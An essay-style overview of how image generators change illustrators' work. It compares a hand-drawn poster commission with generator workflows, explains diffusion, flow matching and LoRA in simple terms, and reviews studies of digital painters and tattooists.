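# Generative image tools and the artist's role: from making pictures by hand to directing them, and who gains access

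## How a picture is made by hand and by an image generator

An image generator is a machine-learning model that produces or edits pictures from text, other images, or both. The instruction a person types or speaks to it is called a prompt. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

Image generators do much of the drawing, painting and rendering that illustrators, concept designers and other artists used to do by hand. An artist who uses one spends more time describing a picture, choosing among versions of it and asking for corrections. This work is direction, roughly what art directors have always done with illustrators. Supporters argue that generators open art-making to people excluded by the need to draw, especially disabled people, while critics argue that they erode artists' skills and reduce their income.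 Both arguments depend on what work goes into a picture and which parts of it a generator does.

### Conception, execution and judgement

Conception is deciding what a picture should show and how it should look. Execution is the physical or manual digital work of producing it. For an illustration, this usually means a rough sketch, line art, colour and finishing details, the four stages that *SakugaFlow* (2025) uses to teach beginners. Judgement is comparing the result with the intention and deciding whether to keep it, correct it or start again. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) summarises research on artists that divides the process in a similar way, into conception, idea development, making, and a last step at which the artist may finish the piece, elaborate on it or abandon it.

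Some experimental evidence suggests that drawing well depends partly on skill in seeing, separate from skill with the hand. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2001 study by Kozbelt in which art students copied images better than other students and also did better on visual tasks that involved no drawing.

The division between conceiving and executing is less clear for sketches, because someone drawing a thumbnail is doing both at once. Designers sketch to work out an idea as well as to record it, and a rough drawing helps partly because it is incomplete and still open to another reading, as *CommSketch* (2026) points out. A tool that removes the drawing step may also remove some of this thinking.

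### One commission, drawn by hand

In *Illustration Step by Step*, Richmond (2008) documented the whole job of making a humorous poster for the Marlin Company, which sells posters about workplace communication. The art director asked by email for five or six older office workers, men and women of different races, concentrating at shiny new computers. A geeky young man sits among them with a manual typewriter, a crank telephone and a few dozen balls of crumpled paper on the floor. One leg of his metal desk has broken off, and telephone books hold up the corner. The caption is a question about whether the reader has the right tools for the job.

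Richmond read the brief, thought about how to convey the message visually, and drew a small rough. Illustrators call these planning sketches thumbnails, and the illustration course at City Tech (2018) teaches students to use them to settle the concept and composition before the final artwork. Richmond enlarged the rough, which the client never saw, pencilled the figures and the room on illustration board, and sent the client a scan for review. The client wanted one correction, a green visor and armbands for the man at the typewriter. Richmond then inked over the lightened pencil, scanned the drawing, and coloured it in Photoshop, starting with flat colours, then adding textures and shadows, and finishing with the faces. Richmond uploaded the file, sent the invoice, and later estimated that the whole job took 12 to 15 hours.

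| Step | Kind of work | Hand control | Stamina | Sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the brief, finding the joke | Conception | Little | Little | For reading only |
| Thumbnail | Conception and execution | Some | Little | Yes |
| Full-size pencil drawing | Mostly execution | High | High | Yes |
| Client's review | Judgement | None | Little | Yes |
| Correction | Execution | High | Little, if small | Yes |
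| Inking | Execution | Very high | High | Yes |
| Scanning and colouring | Execution | High | High | Yes, including colour |
| Delivery and invoice | Administration | Little | Little | For reading only |

Richmond did not time the steps separately or rate their physical demands, so the last three columns are inferred from what each step involves. It still seems fairly clear that execution takes most of the hours and fine hand movements, while sight matters in nearly every step.

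Other commissions follow much the same order. The illustration agency Dutch Uncle says in *A Guide to Commissioning Illustration* that most jobs go through a sketch, a refined sketch and final artwork. According to *AIdeation* (2025), concept designers who invent environments go from a brief through research and sketches to an art director's feedback, sometimes several times, before they polish anything.

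Illustrators have an economic reason to work in this order. In *Sunday Mailbag*, Richmond describes a magazine caricature that began with three loose concepts. The client picked one, asked for fewer jokes about nerds, and wanted a textbook and a coffee cup added. Richmond then made a tight pencil drawing for the client to approve, because changes are much harder once the art is finished. Contracts reflect this difficulty. *Use of illustrations* (2024), a guide from the American design association AIGA, separates "corrections", which are small adjustments to the agreed concept, from "changes", which are new ideas that the parties must negotiate separately.

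Direction was therefore part of the trade long before image generators. In another *Sunday Mailbag* column, Richmond described the job as "50% communication and 50% illustration". This is a working illustrator's rule of thumb, but it suggests that a machine that only draws replaces only part of the job.

### How an image generator works

To train an image generator, developers begin with a large collection of pictures and captions. The makers of HunyuanImage 3.0, an open model, started with more than 10 billion images and kept less than half after filtering, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). Models that describe pictures in words write many of the captions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists the public internet, partner organisations, users and human trainers as sources of training material. Many artists object to the use of their work in training.

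The best-known method is diffusion. During training, software adds random noise, similar to television static, to a picture. The model receives the noisy picture and its caption and estimates the added noise. The training program measures the error, adjusts the model slightly, and repeats this with a vast number of pictures. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, as heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* explains. The result is a picture of the sort that accompanied words like those in the prompt in the training data, not an original recovered from under the noise.

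Many newer models use a close relative called flow matching, whose arithmetic is simpler. In training, software blends noise and a real picture:

mix = (1 − t) × noise + t × picture

Here t runs from 0, all noise, to 1, all picture. The model has to estimate the direction from noise to picture, which is picture − noise. If a point has a value of 0.2 in the noise and 0.8 in the picture, the mix halfway along is 0.5 and the correct direction is +0.6. When the generator makes a new picture, it has only the noise and the prompt, so it estimates a direction, takes a short step, and estimates again. The early estimates are vague, a kind of average over many pictures that would fit the prompt, and they sharpen as a layout emerges.

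Most models work on a compressed version of the picture. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. A common design generates the image at one-eighth of that width and height, then expands it to full size.

The prompt enters at every step. A standard technique, classifier-free guidance, computes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

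When w is greater than 1, the picture follows the words more closely. The cost, as the survey notes, is less variety between pictures.

A random number generator produces the starting noise from a number called the random seed. With the same model, settings, prompt and seed, a person can normally get the same picture again, so people fix the seed when they want to reproduce a result. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) describes this practice. A new seed gives different noise, so the early steps tend towards a different layout and produce a different picture.

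Seeds can affect a picture a good deal. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports a test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open model, using prompts for four objects in some setting. The objects tended to appear in different areas of the frame depending on the seed. One seed gave correct pictures 14 times out of 16, and another only 3 times.

This is also why an interface can offer several answers to one prompt, typically four, each from its own seed, according to *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024). The value of this kind of selection depends on the pictures being different, and in some models they barely are. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found "surprisingly little visual variation" when they sampled one prompt repeatedly in two fast open models, and *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) describes a similar drift towards stereotyped pictures in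 diffusion and flow-matching models generally. Part of the cause is that developers often train a fast model to imitate a slower one in fewer steps, which reduces variety. The training method in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) raised one measure of variety by 37% and 39% on two Stable Diffusion models, though not every measure of image quality improved. When a model's pictures vary too little, an artist who wants real alternatives has to write different prompts.

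### How the leading systems of late 2026 differ

The account above mostly still holds for systems whose makers publish their designs. The survey compares ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 and finds that flow matching has become the usual method, and that the same model now normally both makes and edits pictures.

The main alternative is autoregressive generation, which builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, as a language model does with words. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that this method handles context well, but that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of pieces. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an autoregressive image generator built into a language model, and classes the company's earlier DALL·E as a diffusion model. An autoregressive system picks each piece at random,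 weighted by predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can give different pictures. In hybrid systems, an autoregressive part plans the picture and a diffusion or flow part renders it.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how the most popular closed systems work. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5, from September 2026, does not describe the model's architecture. The survey suggests, in a passage it labels as speculation, that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 wrap the generator in a loop in which a language model plans the picture and rewrites the prompt, a renderer draws it, and a checker sends failures back.

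Prompt rewriting, at least, is well documented in open systems, and it can make a large difference. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 deliberately difficult prompts and counts a picture as correct only if it meets every hard requirement. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 out of 100. When a language model rewrote the prompts, the same generator scored 33.0, although its score on spatial and three-dimensional reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Hu and colleagues also asked language models to write code that draws the picture, without using an image generator. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 this way, higher than every image generator in the test, but its pictures were less attractive.

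When software expands a short prompt into a long one, it adds details that the person never chose, so part of the idea for the picture comes from the software.

### The same commission with a generator

The Marlin Company's art director could use the email to Richmond as an image generator prompt almost unchanged, since it already lists the people, the objects, the wall sign and the mood. The email leaves out the ink-and-colour style associated with *MAD* magazine, which the client knew from Richmond's earlier work, so the director would have to describe it or supply an example.

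An image generator removes the pencilling, inking, scanning and hand colouring. OpenAI says Images 2.6 can make a picture in as little as six seconds at its low quality setting. Comparing this with Richmond's 12 to 15 hours overstates the time saved, because only Richmond's figure includes thinking, review and correction. The thumbnail also becomes optional, and an artist who skips it loses a chance to think about the picture. *reComposer* (2026) observes that illustration normally involves a series of intermediate decisions about story, characters, composition and layout. A single prompt leaves many of these decisions open, and the generator fixes them all in one run.

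Someone still has to find the idea that makes the poster funny, show the result to the client, and deliver a file that a printer can use. The visor and armbands require one more instruction to the image generator. AIGA's distinction between corrections and changes also matters less, since it is based on the cost of redrawing.

The new tasks are writing the prompt, selecting among the results, and inspecting them for errors. Richmond put every object in the drawing, but a generated office might contain a seventh worker, or a desk with all its legs intact and a pile of telephone books beside it. The best image generator that Hu and colleagues tested, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks scored. They chose difficult prompts (one asks for 23 dice that add up to 131), and recent models score about 90% on an older, easier test, so the failure rate on an ordinary brief should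 be far lower. But the Marlin brief specifies a number of people and a physically odd desk, so somebody still has to check the picture for both.

Image generators therefore remove most of the need for hand control and stamina but leave most of the need for sight. On this reasoning, a person who cannot hold a pen for hours should gain more directly than a person who cannot see the result. Only the experience of disabled artists can show whether that is right.

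The evidence has to answer three questions: what the artist still decides, who can now take part, and who is paid. A good answer to one may come with a bad answer to another. An artist might keep every decision that matters and still lose the commission. Someone who could never have inked the poster might now be able to make one, but no one may offer to pay for it. The Marlin Company paid Richmond for a job that took 12 to 15 hours. If its art director can do the remaining steps alone, that fee may shrink, or part of it may go to the company that runs the generator.

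## What the artist can control when directing a generator

If the Marlin Company's art director made the poster alone, the result would depend on how many decisions in the brief the director could settle with the software. Artists can direct a generator with words and add visual control, which means guiding it with a sketch, pose, mask or reference picture. They can also choose among results, correct them, or train a model on their own pictures. The table applies eight controls to the Marlin poster, roughly from the loosest to the most precise, except for agents, which come last because they combine the others.

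| Control | What the artist would supply | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The art director's email | Layout, faces, style of drawing |
| Selection | A choice among several finished offices | Whatever all the versions share |
| Reference image | One of Richmond's earlier drawings | Which of its features to copy |
| Sketch or pose | Richmond's thumbnail | Line, colour and finish |
| Mask | The outline of one man's head, and the words "green visor" | The visor's shape and shading |
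| Edit instruction | "Add a green visor and armbands" | Where they sit, and whether anything else changes |
| Training | A set of Richmond's finished drawings | Which recurring traits count as style |
| Agent | The whole brief, and approval of a plan | The tools and many of the smaller choices |

### Prompts and selection

Prompts work best for things that have names, such as objects, materials, colours and periods. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends describing visible details, including how people stand and where they look, over relying on mood words. One example prompt in the guide asks for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium. OpenAI ran it three times, changing only the "complexity" setting, which controls how much the model plans before rendering. At the low setting, the trophy had a crown on it. At medium, it had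 a laurel wreath, and crests appeared on the shirts. Both versions had a large banner in front of the team, while at the high setting the lettering moved to the stands. The prompt mentions none of these details, including the trophy, so the person who wrote it did not choose them as an illustrator would have.

The best-documented weakness of prompts is that they give poor control over exactly where objects appear. Earlier research cited in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) traces part of this problem to training captions that rarely describe positions, which adds to the effect of the random seed. Even the order in which a prompt mentions objects can bias where they appear, according to *When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?* (2026).

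The best models have improved a good deal at this. Hu and colleagues asked for a still life of exactly eight objects in eight stated relations, including a ball above a box and an eraser inside a bowl. GPT-Image-2 got everything right, while Seedream, ByteDance's generator, failed. But "above" and "inside" are loose requirements compared with those of a designed page. *BizGenEval* (2026), a test of commercial graphics, includes a task that requires each panel's label to sit strictly inside the top-left corner of its frame. All three models in the published comparison failed it, including Nano Banana Pro. OpenAI still warns in its *image generation* guide of difficulty with precise placement in "structured or layout-sensitive compositions". A comic page with lettering needs that precision, while the Marlin poster can mostly do without it.

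Generating pictures to choose from costs very little. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens, its billing units for pictures, so a picture that uses 824 tokens costs about 2.5 cents. Richmond, by contrast, had to draw each of the three rough concepts for the magazine caricature. But an artist can select only what the variants contain, and some of the training that makes models more reliable also makes their pictures more alike.

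*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's pictures and adjusts the model towards those that score well. On prompts for two objects in a given arrangement, the share of pictures containing both objects rose from 40% to 96%. Among those pictures, the share with the right arrangement rose from 39% to 98%. But on prompts that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, such as a book above a laptop, the retrained model set the two objects apart on a plain background, in nearly the same composition for every random seed. An artist can therefore get the requested arrangement but has few compositions to choose from.

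Software can also choose among the generated pictures. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (2026) describes a system that makes several candidates for each picture in a story and keeps the highest-scoring one, because choosing by hand is slow. But according to *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, scoring models of this kind are weak at spatial relations and counting, and the Marlin brief depends on both.

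### Reference images and sketches

A reference image helps with things that are hard to describe in words, such as a particular face or a way of inking a line. Scenario, a platform that offers several companies' models, gives a limit of 10 reference images for GPT Image 2.6 on its *GPT Image* help page. The artist has to state what each image is for, because a photograph of a woman in a red coat could be a reference for the woman, the coat or the light. OpenAI recommends numbering the images and giving each a role.

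References also counter the generator's tendency to use styles common in its training data when a prompt leaves the style open. *The Workflow as Medium* (Ackerman, 2025) describes making two graphic novellas with AI and lists the image generator's "aesthetic biases" among the sources of friction. It also cites research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more similar. The novellas are one practitioner's experience, but anyone who has tried to get an unfashionable drawing style from a generator with words alone would recognise the problem.

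A picture book needs its characters to look the same on every page. OpenAI's Images 2.0 could already return up to eight linked pictures with continuous characters, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0*, but OpenAI says its current models may still occasionally fail to keep recurring characters consistent. *Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes sequences in which a character keeps the same looks but loses the posture, gaze and distance from others that express a personality. A shy girl, for example, may be recognisable on every page but react to each scene as anyone would.

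A sketch lets the artist set position, proportion and overlap, which are hard to describe in words. ChatGPT has had a drawing feature since September, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) presented it as a way to show the layout of a room or the outline of a garment. The user draws roughly and describes the style, and the model fills in the rest, though it may add too much. OpenAI suggests that users who want to turn a drawing into a realistic picture tell the model to preserve the exact layout and perspective and to add no new elements. Some other tools have a slider that sets how far the result may depart from the drawing. A loose setting loses some of the layout, while a strict one is likely to keep the drawing's mistakes.

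Pose guidance works similarly. The artist supplies a stick figure or a photograph, which sets where the limbs go but not how the body or clothes look. Other tools attach a separate description to each region of the canvas. *When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?* used one of these to move the regions while keeping the descriptions and the starting noise the same. With such a tool, an artist could move the broken desk across the office without rewriting the prompt.

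### Masks and edit instructions

When Richmond added the visor by hand, the telephone books under the desk did not change. A mask, which marks the area to repaint, does not guarantee this in OpenAI's models. It is only guidance, and OpenAI says the model may not follow its exact shape. If every pixel in part of a picture has to stay the same, OpenAI recommends pasting the approved edit back into the original, which is ordinary layer work that illustrators already do in Photoshop.

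The newest variant is markup, which OpenAI added to its developer tools in November. The artist circles an object on a transparent layer and describes the change. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user circled a striped vase in a kitchen and asked for it to be solid cobalt blue. Both versions of the model recoloured the vase, kept the dried flowers in it and removed the circle. OpenAI still tells readers to compare the rest of the kitchen with the original photograph.

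Editing by instruction alone needs no drawing, but the model then determines where the change goes and what it includes. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Willison (2026) gave the model a line chart about coding agents and an eight-word instruction to add a raccoon scientist studying it thoughtfully. The model drew the raccoon with glasses, a lab coat and a clipboard, at a desk with a mug bearing OpenAI's logo and three books titled "AI Agents", "Software Engineering" and "Productivity". These details are charming on a blog, but in a paid commission somebody has to notice the logo and ask whether the client may print it.

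Small unwanted changes can also accumulate, because each round starts from the last round's picture. OpenAI advises making one change at a time, repeating the list of things to preserve, and using low complexity for small corrections. Retyping these instructions takes physical effort, which is harder for some disabled artists. OpenAI says Images 2.5 keeps earlier changes more reliably across several edits, and Ideogram advertises that version 4.6 leaves the rest of the picture untouched "edit after edit". Both claims come from the vendors, so an artist would do better to test them on a real job.

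There seems to be a trade-off between following instructions and preserving the subject. *Visual Generation in the New Era* describes a test of 613 edits that changed a subject's pose or shape. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, followed the instructions well but often altered the subject's identity. ByteDance's SeedEdit preserved the subject better but followed instructions less faithfully. In developers' more recent evaluations, closed commercial models led on following instructions, while open models often matched or beat them on consistency. An artist may therefore want one model for correcting a portrait and another for trying out ten poses.

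### Training on the artist's own work

An artist with a settled style can train a model on it. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original model alone and learns a small correction to its weights, the numbers that determine its output:

new weights = original weights + B × A

B and A are narrow tables of numbers. Suppose one layer of the model has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. If B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the layer's total. This makes it practical to train on a fairly small set of pictures.

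The artist chooses the pictures, but the training process determines which of their shared features the software learns. If every drawing in the set shows an office, the software has no way to distinguish the fluorescent light, which is a subject, from the thick ink line, which is the style. The correction also works with only one model. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) compares ways to keep a person recognisable. The researchers had to train a separate LoRA for each open model, and they compared this with supplying reference images and with their own product, a stored profile that works with several models.

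OpenAI's image models do not allow such training. Scenario's *GPT Image 2* help page states this for the spring model, and TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026), a directory entry that cites OpenAI's documentation, states it for the November model. An artist who uses ChatGPT therefore has to convey a personal style through references and words. Ideogram does offer custom models.

### Agents that plan several steps

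An agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and uses other tools to carry them out. Adobe (2026) expanded its Creative Agent in November across Firefly, its studio for AI images and video. The artist can set colours, characters and brand rules once for all projects. In "Plan Mode" the artist reads, edits and approves the agent's plan before it starts, or lets the agent run without approval. The agent can choose which company's model to use. This choice probably affects the look of the picture, given the biases Ackerman reports in particular generators.

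Approving a written plan is a weaker check than approving a rough. Richmond's client saw the office before any inking began, whereas a written plan may read well and still produce a dull composition. Some research systems plan in a form closer to a drawing. *SpatialGuard* (2026) converts the prompt into explicit positions, depths and camera settings before rendering the picture. An artist who could edit those numbers would control placement much more exactly. However, the evaluation used three AI models as judges, so it does not show how well the system would work for artists.

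A little evidence suggests that stored preferences help people feel in control, but it comes from writing and planning, not making pictures. Palani and Ramos (2025) compared Orchid, a text tool that remembers a project's documents, personas and preferences, with the usual mix of web search, chatbot and notebook. Their 12 participants reported more control with Orchid. The work dates from 2023.

### How much information the controls carry

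A rough calculation shows why it is hard to measure an artist's control. The numbers here are illustrative. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of four variants conveys 2 bits. If a word of a prompt carries about 10 bits, a new 30-word prompt conveys 300. An artist who writes a new prompt and picks a variant in each of 100 rounds conveys at most:

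100 × (300 + 2) = 30,200 bits

A 1-megabyte image file holds 8 million bits, so on this count the artist supplied less than 0.4% of the picture and the generator supplied the rest. The artist's true share would be lower, since people reuse most of the previous prompt and the four variants may be nearly the same.

Now suppose the artist draws a sketch of 100 strokes. Three points describe each stroke (a start, a bend and an end), and each point on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares takes 20 bits. Each stroke therefore takes 60 bits and the whole sketch 6,000, a fifth of what the prompts conveyed. Yet the sketch fixes the layout, which 100 rounds of prompting might never get right.

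File size does not measure a painter's decisions either. An uncompressed file of a blank canvas is as large as one of a finished painting with the same dimensions. Richmond's scan of the inked board recorded the board's grain, which Richmond had not drawn. When Richmond filled a wall with flat grey, one decision set many thousands of pixels.

Which features a person specifies therefore matters more than how many bits of information they supply. In the Marlin poster, the broken desk leg matters far more than the weave of the carpet. Creative agency is a person's power to decide the features of a work that matter to them, so it depends on whether the available controls let them set those features. Whether this control also makes the person the author is a separate question.

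### How artists learn the controls

Artists need to know what each control does to use it, and many seem to learn by guessing. Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, studied this in three stages between summer 2024 and summer 2025, before several of the tools described here existed. In the first stage, they interviewed eight artists and hobbyists who were trying an image generator. Most worked by trial and error, and the labels on the controls confused them. One participant ignored the settings and typed "in the box that looks like it's for typing".

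The researchers then surveyed 159 artists and hobbyists. Just over half (52.8%) preferred to learn from third-party tutorials, while 29.6% preferred to experiment on their own and 13.2% preferred the toolmakers' tutorials. Among people who did not prefer tutorials, the most common reason was confusing terminology, cited by 37.0% overall and by 64.5% of those who seldom used digital tools in their art, a group of only about 30 people. Respondents volunteered through online communities and local contacts, so the sample may not represent artists in general.

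For the third stage, Liu and colleagues built a comic-style tutorial that explains in plain language how a generator interprets a prompt. Seventeen people, 11 of them visual artists, each completed two short tasks from text alone and two that started from a sketch or another picture. They did one task of each kind with the tutorial and the other by experimenting, and the researchers varied the order.

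Before the tasks, 10 of the 17 agreed that they understood how these tools work, but their explanations suggested otherwise. Five thought the software searches for online images and combines them, and another five thought it retrieves pictures from an existing collection. Several blamed their own wording when a picture came out wrong. This could waste a lot of effort, because someone who always blames the prompt will keep rewriting it even when the model is at fault or a sketch would fix the problem.

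The tutorial seemed to help. Sixteen participants said it improved their understanding of generating from text, and 15 said the same about working from images. On five-point scales, average satisfaction was 3.91 with the tutorial and 3.36 without it, while average confusion was 2.33 with it and 2.68 without. Confidence and enjoyment hardly differed. The differences and the group were small, and the researchers treat the ratings as context for the interviews, not as a test of the tutorial. Participants may also have rated themselves too favorably. One chose "not confused" for the sketch task, even though the first few pictures lacked the cat that was central to it, but admitted in the interview to having been a little confused.

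Four of the 17 participants resisted the tutorial because they feared it would limit their creative instincts. One of the four still wanted to recommend it to newcomers. Another participant doubted that knowing how the software works leads to better pictures. The study did not test this, because it did not measure picture quality.

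## Which parts of their work artists hand over

Adobe tells artists that they will become creative directors, keeping conception and judgement and handing over execution. In *The age of creative agents* (2026), users set the vision, apply their taste and make the important decisions while an AI agent handles production. In an announcement the same month, Adobe (2026) said that people would supply "vision, judgment, and creative direction" and its assistant would take care of "orchestration and execution".

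Creative director is already a job title. At the 12 American and Canadian agencies in *Beyond Replacement or Augmentation* (2025), creative directors work in project teams with copywriters, art directors, designers and producers, while other managers look after the client. A creative director there has people to do the drawing and some authority over how they do it. The title would fit an artist using an image generator only if the artist decided what the picture shows, left the making to the software, and had a real say in how the work gets done. Several studies of working artists bear on this, though most rely on interviews with small groups.

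### Five years with Chinese digital painters

A study from China offers the most useful evidence because it began before image generators were widely available. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed 17 digital painters from 2021 to 2025. Eleven worked professionally, in game studios, publishing houses or design firms, and six painted as a hobby. Each year, all 17 rated the same 12 statements from 0 to 10 and gave an interview of about an hour.

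| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude to using generative AI in creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarification | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |
| Painters interviewed | 17 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |

Attitudes toward generative AI worsened in 2022 and then improved. In 2021, only one of the 17 used it in creative work, and some thought of it as a toy. A year later, AI pictures were all over social media, and more of the painters had tried the tools. They called the results "garbage" and "worthless collages". The average attitude score then rose by almost seven points in two years, as the pictures improved and colleagues and clients started using the tools.

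Concern about copyright rose along with approval. A painter who has begun delivering partly generated work to clients has more reason to want the rules clarified than one who refuses to use the tools. In the early interviews, the painters worried that companies would train models on their drawings. Later they also asked who owned the partly generated work they were now producing.

These scores should be read with caution. The 2025 paper gives the number of participants in the last two years as 13, but its appendix lists 14, and no set of 13 whole-number answers averages 8.07. With 14 people, the fall from 8.07 to 7.57 amounts to seven points, so one or two disillusioned painters could account for it. The earlier rise is far too large to explain this way. Meng and colleagues measured each attitude with a single question and ran no significance tests, since they meant the scores to describe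 this group and to guide the interviews. The scores for one statement are especially hard to interpret, because painters rated whether they held an opinion, good or bad, about where AI-assisted art is heading, and enthusiasts and sceptics should both have agreed.

The scores also do not always match the interviews. Concern that AI makes artworks more alike fell from 7.40 in 2022 to 2.57 in 2024 and changed little the next year, yet in 2025 six of the 14 painters complained in interviews that AI pictures had become monotonous. The tools they were rating had also changed since 2021, when "generative AI" mostly meant avatar apps, style-transfer toys and Photoshop filters.

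Still, a group that mostly disliked these tools in 2022 seems to have mostly accepted them by 2024. The average does not show what its members used the tools for.

### What the painters gave up and what they kept

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Human End?*, went back to the interviews with that question. They introduce the term "agency partitioning" for how an artist divides tasks, responsibilities (such as delivering work a client can use), values and claims (such as authorship) between a person and an AI system at a given time. A painter can therefore let the software paint the backgrounds while denying that it is an author. They call a later change to the division "repartitioning".

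The term describes what artists do but does not predict it. It is still more informative than an adoption rate, because two painters who both "use AI" may have handed over different parts of their work.

Between 2022 and 2024, several of the painters handed over references, colour schemes, backgrounds, rough sketches and client drafts. They kept the final selection, the corrections, the features that make their style recognisable, and responsibility for the delivered work. Four cases, numbered as in Meng and colleagues' study, show how much the division varied. The last column is inferred from the painters' descriptions.

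| Painter | Gave to the generator | Kept | Closest familiar role |
|---|---|---|---|
| P15, graphic designer | Rough sketches to show clients | The general idea and the talk with the client | Art director, at the sketch stage |
| P6, game artist | Backgrounds, colour references, some rough layouts | The character's face | Lead artist with an assistant |
| P14, hobbyist | Base colours | Sketch, corrections, final pass | Illustrator with a colourist, then retoucher |
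| P4, hobbyist and design student | No settled division | Unsure what is left | None |

Adobe places the dividing line between conception and execution. Only P15 comes close to that line, and even P15 gave up some conception, since artists partly work out their ideas in rough sketches. P14 divided the process differently. P14 always draws the sketch by hand, lets the software lay in the base colours (the stage where P14 used to get stuck), then fixes whatever looks wrong and paints the details, also by hand.

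P6 will not let the software touch a character's face, because that would feel like "just approving someone else's work instead of drawing". Approving other people's work is a large part of a creative director's job, so P6 seems to have understood that role and rejected it for the part of the picture that mattered most.

P4 had the hardest time. In 2022 P4 had dismissed AI pictures as "visual gibberish". By 2025 P4 found that the software could do, or nearly do, each of the things P4 had learned over years of practice (composition, colour, line and character design), and said, "I just don't know where I fit."

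P8, who worked in game art at a large company, had a similar change of view. In 2022, P8 thought the studio's work was safe because AI could not handle composition, mood or a consistent story. By 2025, after leaving the company, P8 no longer thought so.

These painters may differ in why they keep a task. P4 and P8 looked for tasks that the software did badly, and there were fewer of those every year. P6 and P14 kept tasks because doing them made the picture feel like their own, and a better generator does not remove that reason. This interpretation rests on four people's accounts, and a professional can keep painting the face themselves only as long as clients will wait for it. The two papers also quote some of the same painters' statements in noticeably different words, so the meaning of a quotation is more reliable than its exact wording.

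Artists who handed work over did not always control the time they saved. P2, an illustrator, went from one concept drawing a week to three or four a day. Clients then asked for more options and more rounds of revision, for about the same money. P2 was choosing and correcting more than before, but at the clients' direction.

### Professionals, hobbyists and tattooists

In the surveys, professionals were more favourable towards AI than hobbyists by 2025, with an overall attitude averaging close to 8 against about 6. They also worried less that AI would reduce demand for art (about 2.5 against nearly 4). The most likely explanation is that deadlines and clients gave professionals more reason to use the tools, while hobbyists were freer to be selective.

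But this comparison covers only five professionals and three hobbyists, whom Meng and colleagues chose because their status had not changed in five years. That excludes P7 and P8, whom the appendix lists as no longer professional from 2023. The professionals compared had therefore all stayed in work, and may worry less about demand than those who had not.

A study of artists who work mainly in physical materials found a similar split. In *Towards A Diffractive Analysis of Prompt-Based Generative AI*, Rajcic, Llano and McCormack (2024) gave each of seven artists, most of them tattooists, a version of Stable Diffusion trained on at least 30 pictures of that artist's work. The artists used their models however they liked for two weeks, then gave interviews. All seven preferred their personal model to the standard one.

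The four artists who made a full-time living from tattooing were the ones who wanted to hand over simple tasks to save time. Christina wanted to change the line width of a drawing or turn it into a stencil with one click. Andre hoped to get faster at "the most inane part of the job". The other three did not yet make a living from their art, and two of them, Georgia and Alex, valued the model mainly for the unexpected directions it suggested.

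Georgia used an image generator early on and then redrew parts of the results by hand, because pictures that were only saved on a computer would be forgotten. Kyle, a tattooist with 15 years' experience, wanted convincing variations on existing work. After 20 unsatisfactory attempts at a metal flower, Kyle got closer by rewriting the prompt, but found the process less engaging than sketching on an iPad.

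The model was already old in 2024, and a current one would probably manage the flower. But better software would not change Georgia's reason for redrawing. A tattooist uses a generated picture as a reference or a design, and still has to make the tattoo that the customer pays for. Digital painters lack this protection because the generator's output is already in the form they deliver.

Directing has some precedent in the fine arts. Zak, a painter and tattooist in the same study, said that many contemporary artists already "give prompts to the artist assistants", who then make the work. Prompting software would replace little of what a painter with such a workshop does, but most of the daily work of a painter who works alone.

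### Artists who used machine learning before 2020

Many of the first artists to work with machine learning are not comfortable with image generators, despite their experience. For *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution*, Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 artists, mostly in late 2024, who had begun working with machine learning before 2020. Counts are out of 29 because two of the artists work as a duo and were interviewed together.

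Much of the early work in this scene involved a good deal of manual labour. Artists collected their own training pictures, trained small models and made use of the errors, so they decided what went into the model as well as what came out. Anna Ridler, for example, exhibited a huge hand-collected set of tulip photographs in *Myriad (Tulips)* (2018), along with a video from a model trained on them.

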